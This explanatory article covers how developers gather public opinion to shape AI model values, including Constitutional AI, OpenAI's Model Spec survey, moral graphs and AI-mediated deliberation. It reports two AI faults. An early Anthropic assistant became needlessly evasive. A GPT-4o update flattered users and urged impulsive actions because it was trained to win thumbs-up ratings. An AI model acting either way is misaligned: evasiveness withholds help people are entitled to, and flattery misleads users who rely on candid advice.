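# Building public values into AI models before release: how opinions are gathered, and whether principal components show what people share

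## What does it mean to ask the public before a model is released?

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of writing and then produces text. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, and the companies behind them decide how the assistants behave, including which requests they refuse, how they handle political questions, and whether they tell a user that a plan is bad. Asking the public before a model is released means collecting many people's views on these choices while the developer can still use the results to train the model. Participants may have used earlier models for years, and the views they give include their complaints about those models.

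Anthropic wrote in its policy brief *Collective Constitutional AI* that a small number of developers set the values of AI models and that the public has little opportunity to weigh in. How much a public process can change this depends on the stage of development at which a model acquires its values.

### The stages of building a model

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. At this stage, the model can continue a passage like a doctor or a crank, because the collection contains writing by both. The choice of documents matters, but nobody has yet specified how the model should treat a user.

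Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes two main kinds of data for it. One consists of requests paired with good answers written by people, which the model learns to imitate. The other is preference data: a request, several possible answers, and people's judgements of which answer is better. Most of the deliberate choices about values happen at this stage. Staff select the requests and write instructions for the paid workers who compare answers, and the workers then apply their own judgement. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that in Anthropic's earlier work, the workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant became evasive as a result, sometimes for the rest of a conversation. No one had written evasiveness down as a goal, and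 the company considered it a defect.

Release comes last. The developer can still change the model afterwards, or its instructions and filters, but by then people are using it.

These stages overlap more than the outline shows. Anthropic trained Claude on machine-written documents about the company's guidelines for the model, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, all in the style of ordinary pre-training text. The model's behaviour improved and stayed better through later training. So developers can introduce values through ordinary text before anyone compares pairs of the model's answers.

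OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Many people have a say in these documents, but each company writes and approves its own. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to its document, the Model Spec. Dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The company also credits public feedback for many revisions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists two lead authors, three other named people, several Claude models and many further contributors, and thanks external reviewers.

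### Reward models and Constitutional AI

A model produces far too many answers during training for people to judge each one. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, on a sample of people's choices between answers, and use it to score the rest. A common method gives every answer a number *r* and sets the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means that about 88 people in 100 would pick A. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Bai and colleagues write that this usually requires tens of thousands of human judgements or more. Besides the labour involved, they point out that nobody can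 read and summarise so many judgements, so the values in them remain implicit.

In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues replaced all the human judgements about harm with roughly ten written principles in plain English. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out bad answers, such as one for help in breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommended a fictitious app. The researchers then told it to identify anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal in its answer, and it replied that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the model advised against the idea and warned of legal trouble. The researchers repeated this cycle with principles drawn at random, then trained a model on the final answers.

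In the second phase, that model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a model picked the one that better satisfied a principle. The method still trains a reward model on human choices about helpfulness, but these picks replace human labels about harm. Paid workers preferred the resulting assistant to ones that had learned about harm from human labels.

Written principles make public input easier, because a thousand people can usefully debate ten sentences but not tens of thousands of labels. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) emphasises that people can inspect and understand principles in natural language. Bai and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they had chosen the original ten principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and said that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

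In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains its reasons (*Claude's new constitution*). Claude uses the document to write practice conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic can use the results to train later models. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, considers this use more important than giving the document to a model as instructions. The change makes public authorship harder in one respect, because votes on short statements easily produce a list of principles but not the reasons behind it. Anthropic now thinks those reasons help a model handle cases that no principle covers.

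### Values, preferences, principles and rules

The things a public process can ask people about differ more than everyday speech suggests. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences (what the person would want if rational and well informed), interests, and values. Four terms matter most for public input. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they have felt lonely since a death in the family.

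| Term | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A belief about what is good or worth promoting | The wellbeing of people who confide in the assistant matters. |
| Preference | A choice of one option over another | A participant compares two replies and picks the one that mentions a counsellor. |
| Principle | General guidance that leaves its application to judgement | Choose the reply that shows more care for the person's wellbeing. |
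| Rule | An instruction that settles the case in advance | "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics." |

Askell and colleagues discuss the rule as a warning. They fear that a model trained to follow it even when a referral does the person no good would learn a much broader habit of protecting itself at that person's expense. That would be nearly the opposite of the value that presumably inspired the rule. They favour values and judgement for most purposes, but they grant that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to get around. They keep absolute prohibitions for a few very dangerous kinds of request.

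Inferring a value from a preference is no more reliable. The participant who picked the reply with the counsellor may care about the user's wellbeing, think that machines should stay out of grief altogether, or have liked the shorter reply. Gabriel notes that any observed behaviour could be the best way to pursue many different goals. He adds that people sometimes prefer what harms them, and that those who have had few opportunities may have learned to want less than they are entitled to.

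Values have the opposite weakness, because they settle too little. OpenAI makes this point about honesty, which it calls a good value "but not a complete decision procedure". Almost everyone would also endorse wellbeing, but two people who endorse it equally strongly could want opposite replies for the grieving user. Ninety per cent of people could support a value and still split evenly over what the assistant should say, so anyone reporting a figure for public agreement needs to specify what people agreed on.

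### Elicitation, aggregation and training

Turning public opinion into model behaviour takes three steps. Elicitation gets people to state what they value or how they want a model to behave. Aggregation combines their answers into one result, such as a list of principles or a score. Training then makes the model's behaviour fit that result. A developer that runs the process can decline the public's proposals before training.

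For the survey in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four candidate answers to each of between 5 and 20 requests on which opinions might reasonably differ, and explained each ranking. The survey therefore collected preferences, as the table defines them. Participants did not have to read the Model Spec or comment on its text.

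OpenAI then had to turn those preferences into proposed wording. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of drafting changes to narrow these gaps. In one, a model proposed amendments and kept those that raised agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the amendments. The researcher noticed things the automatic method missed, including that participants would want the assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this approach would be impractical with a million participants.

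OpenAI then reviewed the proposed changes internally, adopting some, postponing others and setting some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It also said that a proposal was less likely to succeed the higher it reached in the Model Spec's hierarchy of authority. Users cannot override the hard rules at the top of that hierarchy, but they can change the defaults lower down by asking. The public therefore had the most influence over settings that users could already change. That influence still matters because a default applies to every conversation in which nobody asks for something else.

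Amending the document does not by itself change a model. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the Model Spec or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and that a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that fail in new situations.

Each step can go wrong without any sign of it in the others. Researchers chose the requests in advance, and participants judged each one separately, without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI never asked the participants whether the wording of the final proposals matched what they had meant. This omission seems the most serious problem for any claim that the public wrote the rules, because turning rankings into sentences took so much interpretation, some of it by a model.

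### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of software for mapping opinion. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the best-known example, Polis, as an open-source platform that governments, academics, journalists and citizens around the world have used to learn what large groups think. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, which experiments with new forms of collective decision-making, applied such tools to AI in a series of pilots. Its *Alignment Assemblies* page lists one with OpenAI on the risks that most worry Americans, one with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs on generative AI, and one with Anthropic in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a chatbot.

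On Polis, participants submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The software summarises the votes with principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few directions along which the rows of a table differ most. If every participant agrees that a chatbot should not help to plan a murder, the votes on that statement don't distinguish one participant from another, so it has no effect on the resulting map of opinion. A statement that splits the participants down the middle can shape the map strongly. But a developer looking for principles to train into a model wants statements that everyone agrees with, and it is far from obvious how a method that finds the largest differences between people could help to find them.

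## How does asking early differ from releasing a model and patching it?

Developers learn a lot about their models from user complaints, without running a survey. A company can release a model, see what goes wrong, and patch it by changing the model itself, its instructions or its filters. Patching probably accounts for most of the influence the public has had on AI models so far. Surveying people before release takes time and money, so the case for it depends on whether developers learn things from it that they would not learn from complaints, or learn the same things early enough to matter.

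A developer can also survey the public about the written rules for models that people already use, as OpenAI did in 2025. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Asking before release | Patching after release | Asking about the rules for models in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose views the developer gets | A recruited sample, which can include people who never use AI | Users who rate answers or write in, and outside critics | A recruited sample |
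| What they comment on | General principles, or answers to prepared requests | What the model did in real conversations | Answers to prepared requests, or the text of the rules |
| What they can know | How earlier models behaved | How this model behaves | How current models behave, if they use them |
| What the developer can still change | Most choices made in post-training, and in principle the plan to release | Instructions within hours and the model through more training, but not copies that others have downloaded | The document, and later the models that the developer trains on it |

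### The release-and-patch loop

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the OpenAI researcher Jie Tang described the loop of releasing a model and patching it to Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. The transcript, *Conversation with Niffer Nan and Jie Tang*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, records Jie Tang's personal views, not OpenAI's.

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, partly to learn how people would interact with it. The company watches as some users look for ways to exploit the model and others press the like or dislike button. Some also write a long paragraph about why an answer was a problem, which Jie Tang considered a very valuable channel for feedback. OpenAI uses these examples to produce new training data, retrains the model and releases it again, and users start finding fault with the new version. Jie Tang hoped for a "virtuous loop"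 in which models become better aligned as more people use them.

A developer can patch a released model only if it keeps control of it. Jie Tang recalled that when OpenAI first offered GPT-3, some customers used it for things like child sexual abuse material, and the company wanted to be able to block them. It could because GPT-3 ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can improve the next version, but it can't take back the copies people already have. Tang thought developers might gradually make older models open while keeping control of the newest and most dangerous ones, and said the safety concern was greatest for decisions that can't be reversed.

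### User ratings and the GPT-4o withdrawal

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened, including the part user ratings played.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, which cover things like whether the answer is correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The company decides how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI's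 early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

Giving more weight to a useful signal, such as predicted user ratings, can make a model more flattering even if nobody intends it. Suppose a user asks about leaving a job to sell a doubtful invention. With invented numbers, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings get a share *w* of the total weight and the main signal gets the rest, the candid reply scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The candid reply scores higher when *w* is below one third. Above that point, the flattering reply scores higher, and training makes replies like it more common.

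OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before the launch. Its automated tests of behaviour generally had good results, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the model, which it later described as the wrong decision.

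The company responded quickly. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This is weak support for asking the public earlier, because OpenAI did consult users before the full launch, through the A/B test, and gave their approval more weight than the testers' doubts. It also had a suitable written rule, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. The problem was the kind of opinion the ratings collected. A thumbs-up records how one reply struck one person at the moment of reading. The same person might well say, if asked, that an assistant should warn people who have bad business plans.

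In a related criticism of training on individual feedback, Audrey Tang argues that people who talk to an assistant alone tend to reward short-term satisfaction, so they let flattery pass and give a thumbs-down to answers that push back. Tang sees promise in models that learn from a community's feedback. Communities can enjoy flattery too, so this approach needs evidence. But it does address a gap in individual ratings, which leave out the colleague or spouse who has to live with an impulsive decision the assistant encouraged.

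OpenAI's remedies mostly stay within the loop of releasing a model and patching it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. In a fuller account, it added that behaviour problems could now block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good, and that in some cases volunteers might try a model in an "alpha" phase before release. The alpha phase is the most interesting of these for public input because people could comment on the actual model while the company could still hold it back. But volunteers are not a representative sample, and if the company asks them only whether they like the model, it may get the same answer as in April.

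### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's 2025 survey of about 1,000 people gathered opinions late, but it asked participants little about what they had seen a model do. They could have seen one act, since ChatGPT had been in use for more than two years and the Model Spec since 2024. Instead of reporting on their own conversations, they ranked candidate answers to synthetic requests that OpenAI had selected. For each request, OpenAI generated three answers to cover a realistic range of opinion on how to respond and added a fourth from GPT-4o.

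Participants also scored criteria for a good answer. In a later description of the data, OpenAI explains that a positive score meant "do this", a negative score meant "avoid this", and the size of the score, from 0 to 10, showed how much the participant cared. People could write their own criteria, but no one else saw or rated them. On Polis, an unexpected idea from one participant could have won support from the others.

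The headline result, agreement of about 80%, measures participants' agreement with GPT-5 Thinking's reading of the Model Spec. If the figure counts pairs of answers on which both preferred the same one, random rankings would reach 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the document, so some of the agreement may come from the model having learned what people tend to like, regardless of what the Model Spec says. Having the same model rank the answers without the document would show how much of the agreement the document accounts for.

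Participants largely agreed with the Model Spec's principles on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The company sorted the remaining gaps into two kinds. Some needed only clearer wording, because the existing principles already allowed what participants wanted. Closing the others would have required changing a principle, and these changes met more resistance. For example, reviewers asked whether a permissive rule might enable mass manipulation, or whether the model could reliably work out a user's intentions. The survey had not asked participants to consider these questions.

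OpenAI adopted some of the proposals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news item, describes an update to the guidance on generating political content, one of the areas where participants and the Model Spec had diverged. The survey had a modest influence by revealing a disagreement that OpenAI might otherwise have missed, and the company then decided how to respond.

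### Public input in the 2026 documents

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as a response to models that take more consequential actions and need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company will keep improving the document as it learns from research, real-world use and feedback. It mentions no new public survey. Public opinion may well have influenced the revision through ordinary feedback, but an outsider would struggle to trace any particular sentence to it.

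The revision also changes what OpenAI might ask the public. OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and the model should now adapt its style to what people prefer. Questions such as how warm the assistant should be, which a representative sample could have settled for everyone, now depend more on the individual user. OpenAI kept firmer defaults elsewhere. A user can explicitly ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one just because it guesses the user would like it, a restriction that the events of April 2025 make easy to understand.

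Outsiders could comment once the text was public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy, but OpenAI had removed whole sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a "style" to retire. A representative panel might have agreed or found the phrase embarrassing. Either way, the objection came after OpenAI had made the change, and OpenAI would now have to weigh it against everything else that might go into the next version.

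Anthropic consulted outside experts and earlier Claude models on its 2026 constitution, but its account of the process mentions no vote or survey of the public. In 2023, the company had trained an experimental model on principles chosen by the public. Both companies have therefore tried public input, but they relied chiefly on their own staff for their main documents in 2026.

### How early "early" has been

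The public consultations that people call early have taken place before release but after pre-training. This timing makes sense because developers make most of their deliberate choices in post-training, which they can repeat without paying for pre-training again. It would also be hard to ask the public a useful question about a trillion words of training text.

However, some faults begin in pre-training. Audrey Tang told Jie Tang that ChatGPT pretended to be fluent in Taigi, Hakka and Taiwan's indigenous languages while getting them wrong, and guessed that OpenAI had not taken these languages into account in the original training. Jie Tang was hopeful that later stages could fix this, because larger models seemed to need less additional data to become good at something. Audrey Tang replied that the language was only part of the problem, because a model could learn to speak Taigi and still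 carry norms from elsewhere. The transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs describes a plan to train local versions of an open model on feedback from speakers of such languages. If Jie Tang is right about the data, asking people after pre-training is less of a disadvantage than it might seem, though speakers of a small language would still depend on somebody deciding to ask them.

Public input can also affect the decision to release a model. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to complete a sentence about what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for the public, and to rank one another's answers over two weeks. Andresen (2023) wrote in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, on OpenAI's forum, that the resulting list of risks would inform the company's model evaluations and release criteria. The organisers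 expected the public to raise concerns and experts to work out what tests could plausibly measure.

Democracy Technologies, an outlet that covers digital participation, reports that the two most popular answers concerned people relying too heavily on something they did not understand and the need for sufficient regulation. Worry about too much regulation came last. OpenAI responded by committing to explore public input further but described no specific steps. The outlet also noted that the public could not use the experimental model that Anthropic had trained on the public's principles. Although these pilots consulted people early enough for their views to affect a great deal, the developers had promised to change little.

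### The case for each side

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the philosopher of technology David Collingridge pointed out that a society can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Both sides of the argument about public input can appeal to this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma.

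Those who favour late input can argue that principles a panel wrote two years earlier would miss a lot, because people are bad at predicting how a model will be used. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI wrote that it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, so a public panel in early 2024 would have had little reason to discuss it. OpenAI also says that many unusual situations appear only when models are used at scale, and it has had to add rules for autonomous agents and for users under 18 as its products changed. It usually writes its Model Spec to aim no more than three months ahead of how its models behave at the time.

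People who have used a model can also say what bothers them without having to imagine it. Someone whose brother was encouraged by a model to stop speaking to his family can object to that reply more easily than they could have predicted it when asked about "wellbeing". This is much of the appeal of proposals such as Jessica Dai's for gathering public feedback on deployed systems.

The argument for early input is that people and businesses quickly come to depend on how a model behaves. Jie Tang mentioned a company that used a language model to extract pay and job titles from advertisements. Any business like that has a reason to want the model to stay the same. Users also come to expect certain behaviour. Audrey Tang thought in 2023 that ChatGPT had already set a norm for how chatbots should behave, and that new ones that fell short would do badly in the market. Audrey Tang welcomed this because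 the norm seemed good. But a poor default could become the standard in the same way, and the people rating the answers would by then be users accustomed to it.

Asking early can also include people whom patching leaves out. Someone who refuses to use chatbots will never press a thumbs-down button, even though a chatbot may write their child's homework or screen their job application. But an early process does not always include these people. In the exercise with Anthropic, the organisers screened out people without some prior knowledge of AI to avoid off-topic statements, according to Democracy Technologies. This was practical, but it excluded many of the people whom patching also leaves out.

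How much the dilemma matters seems to depend on the part of the technology in question. OpenAI removed the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, with far less effort than rerouting a motorway would take. Collingridge's second difficulty, that a technology is hard to change once it is established, is fairly mild for the conversational style of a model that runs on the developer's own computers, so it makes sense to release carefully and learn. The difficulty is much more serious for a model that anyone can download, and for habits that spread across a whole population. Some of the harm a bad version does to individuals is also permanent, even if the version is withdrawn within a week.

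Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. For AI, this suggests using the public's limited attention before release on choices that would be hard to undo, including whether to publish a model's weights, what the model must never help with, and which defaults to set for hundreds of millions of people who won't know they could ask for something else. Choices that are easier to change, such as the model's tone, can wait until users complain.

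This division of labour is a judgement, and neither of the best-known exercises tests it. OpenAI's survey compared people's rankings with its own rules. Anthropic's experiment compared a list of principles from the public with one from the company, and both lists existed before training began. To compare early input directly with patching, a developer would need to build two assistants from the same pre-trained model. One would follow principles that a representative sample had agreed in advance. The other would begin with the developer's usual principles and go through several rounds of complaints and updates, at similar cost. A fresh sample would then use both without knowing which was which. The trial would have to run for months, because people may like a flattering assistant at first, as users in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o seemed to.

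## How can AI help collect values from many people?

A questionnaire can reach thousands of people cheaply, but somebody has to write the questions and possible answers in advance and may leave out something people care about. Conversations are better for finding such omissions, but they have always been expensive because somebody has to hold them, read the transcripts and work out what they have in common. AI can now do most of this work, although the more it does, the harder it becomes to tell whose values the developer has collected. Existing methods range from websites where software only picks the next statement a person sees to systems in which an AI agent debates on the person's behalf.

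### Voting on other people's statements

On Polis, people see one statement at a time and can vote on it but not reply to it. The votes form a vote matrix, a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, and most of it is empty. Suppose 1,000 people submit 1,000 statements and each person votes on 40. The table then holds 40,000 votes out of a possible million, an average of 40 per statement. The software chooses which statement to show next, which affects which statements get enough votes to judge their support. Even an excellent statement may get too few votes if it is submitted on the last day.

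Some platforms predict the answers that people didn't give. According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Remesh does this with collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, which draws on the answers of people who responded similarly. Part of the measured agreement is therefore based on predicted votes.

The same paper points out that these platforms handle large numbers of people by limiting what each participant can do. Someone who agrees with only half of a statement can't express that by voting. They can write a better version, but people who have already voted may never see it.

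### Interviews by chatbot

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argued that a vote for a statement often doesn't show which value is behind it. In their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot asks people about the values behind their views. They tried it with 500 Americans who matched the country's population by age, sex and political affiliation.

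Each participant picked one of three messages that a user might send to an assistant. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. In another, a parent asked how to make a ten-year-old do his homework and behave. In the third, a user asked what weapons the 6 January rioters had used. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked the participant what an assistant should consider when answering.

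People often began with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". The researchers had given the chatbot several ways to get past the slogan. It could ask what good thing a rule was meant to protect, or ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value. If nothing came to mind, it could ask about someone the participant admired, and what that person would pay attention to when making the choice.

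The chatbot turned the answers into a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to when choosing. The list leaves out purely practical criteria. In the researchers' example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects a value. Cards are much more specific than single words. "Honesty" could become a card about matching claims to the evidence, or one about noticing how other people might misread one's words. Participants could edit the card until it satisfied them, and 97% ended up with one.

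To compare the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories in which a fictional person switches from choosing by one value to choosing by another. Each participant read three stories close to their own concerns and said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers considered value A wiser than value B in some context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there, because A clarifies what mattered about B or balances it against something else. If most people said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the context, such as advising someone in distress. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

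To find the leading values, they used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. Each card gets the same starting score and passes a large share of its total along its arrows. Suppose the starting score is 1, the share is 85%, and arrows run from B to A and from A to D. B scores 1, A scores 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85, and D scores 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 ≈ 2.57. A and D each have one incoming arrow, but D ranks higher because it improves on A, which already improves on B.

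The 500 participants took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. About 89% felt that the process represented them well. The researchers also showed people their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. Participants in two Polis exercises with comparable samples gave lower ratings on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy.

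Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped to use the graph to identify expertise without anyone appointing experts. They found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these people expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more participants voted, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. It came up in only 22% of those conversations, or about 13 people, so the example is encouraging but limited evidence.

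The stories seem to be the weakest part. The researchers designed the prompts so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One check would be to reverse the stories, so that the character moves from the supposedly wiser value to the other one, and count how many people still say yes. The researchers also hadn't trained a model on the graph when they published, so they couldn't tell whether anyone would like the resulting assistant.

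Anthropic has since used chatbots to interview far more people. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a trial with 1,250 professionals. Claude drafts an interview plan from the researchers' goals, and the researchers edit it. Claude then interviews each person for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its questions to the answers, and helps analyse the transcripts.

In the same month, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries accepted within a week. The main question in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* was what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Claude sorted each answer into one main category. The largest, at 18.8%, was doing better and more meaningful work, followed by personal growth and help with managing daily life.

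Many people began by talking about productivity. When Claude followed up by asking what that would make possible, some who had wanted to automate their emails said they wanted more time with their families. A questionnaire would probably have recorded only the wish to automate emails. But an interviewer who keeps asking for the deeper hope also suggests to people what a good answer sounds like, so it is hard to know how many would have mentioned their families if asked differently.

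People's descriptions of themselves can also be wrong. In the trial with professionals, 65% said AI mainly collaborated with them in their work, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, the split was almost even. The company suggests several possible explanations, including that the samples differed and that people see their use of AI as more collaborative than it is.

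Anthropic's interviews and a conventional survey it ran at about the same time gave quite different pictures of how much people worry about work. In the survey, Anthropic (2026) asked a representative sample of 51,993 Americans to choose their hopes and fears from fixed lists, and 64% were worried about job loss. In the interviews, only 22.3% raised jobs or the economy as a concern. Some of the gap comes from the format, since it is easier to tick an item on a list than to bring it up unprompted. The comparison is also rough because the interviewees were Claude users from all over the world, and in the survey, people who used AI at work every day worried less about jobs than people who never used it.

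The interviews were about what people want from AI in general. If someone wants more time with their family, a developer would still have to work out how that should affect an assistant's answers.

### Group statements drafted by AI

Interviews leave a developer with thousands of separate answers. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained models to turn people's differing opinions into a statement they could all accept.

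Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in small groups. Each person wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model read the group's paragraphs and wrote 16 candidate statements. A reward model then predicted how strongly each person would agree with each candidate, given what that person had written, and a formula combined the predictions into one score for the group:

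W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here *uᵢ* is the predicted agreement of person *i*, *n* is the number of people, and α sets how much weight the least satisfied people get. α can be 0 or any positive number, with a separate formula at 1. When α is 0, the score is the average. As α grows, the score approaches the predicted agreement of the least satisfied person. Suppose three people would rate a divisive statement 7, 7 and 2, and a blander one 5, 5 and 5. The divisive statement has the higher average, at 5.3, but the bland one scores higher when α is large.

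Changing α made no reliable difference in the experiment, either to average agreement or to the agreement of the strongest dissenter. According to the researchers, this is because the statements with the highest average agreement already reflected minority views.

More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the trained model's statements to those of models that had only received instructions. They preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time, although those members were giving their own views rather than trying to speak for everyone. In about 41% of the rounds where a question had divided the group, the model produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

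Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) extended this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* by letting people criticise the draft. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Usually five people take part. They write their opinions privately, rank several statements drafted by the AI, and criticise the top-ranked one. The system revises that statement in response, and they rank the new versions.

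To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers set up 75 groups of six and had one member of each write the group's statement. These mediators were trained and promised a generous bonus for winning, but they weren't professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings, but people still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

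The machine was somewhat better than an amateur mediator. Its larger advantage is probably speed, since it drafts in seconds what takes a person several minutes. The discussion also seemed to help, as people preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time, depending on the sample.

People's own views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement in a group as the gap between the shares on each side, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. It didn't change in separate groups that only read and rated one another's opinions, so reading other people's opinions was not enough. But there was a similar rise when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that much of the effect came from the procedure.

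Most of the study's 5,734 participants came from an online recruitment platform. The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who represented the UK population, and found a similar rise in agreement. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly didn't hear from experts before deliberating, as citizens' assemblies normally do, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may end up with a well-written statement of it.

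*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. This objection has some force for a developer writing principles. If a group of five is split over whether an assistant should ever discuss methods of suicide, a clear account of the split may be more useful than a sentence all five can accept.

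Some people will not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports on a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were reacting to the idea and had not seen what such a system writes. But a developer would particularly want the views of people who are reluctant, and the method may put them off.

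### Taiwan's assembly on deepfake fraud

People using the Habermas Machine never talk to each other, but participants did in an online assembly that Taiwan held in March 2024 on what to do about scams that use fake voices and videos. In *Communal AI for a Plural World*, Audrey Tang describes how the assembly worked. Tang was a minister at the time and strongly advocates the method, so this is an insider's account.

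The organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers asking what people should do together about deepfake fraud. They chose 447 people who were representative of the population from those who signed up, and put them in online groups of about ten. Only ideas with enough support within a group went further. One group proposed labelling every social media advertisement as a probable scam until somebody digitally signed for it. Another wanted platforms to repay victims the full amount they lost through an unsigned advertisement.

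After about an hour, language models began combining the ideas from the 45 rooms into one package. Experts answered questions about feasibility, and the participants voted. More than 85% supported the package, and Tang says the rest could live with it. Parliament passed two laws based on it within a few months.

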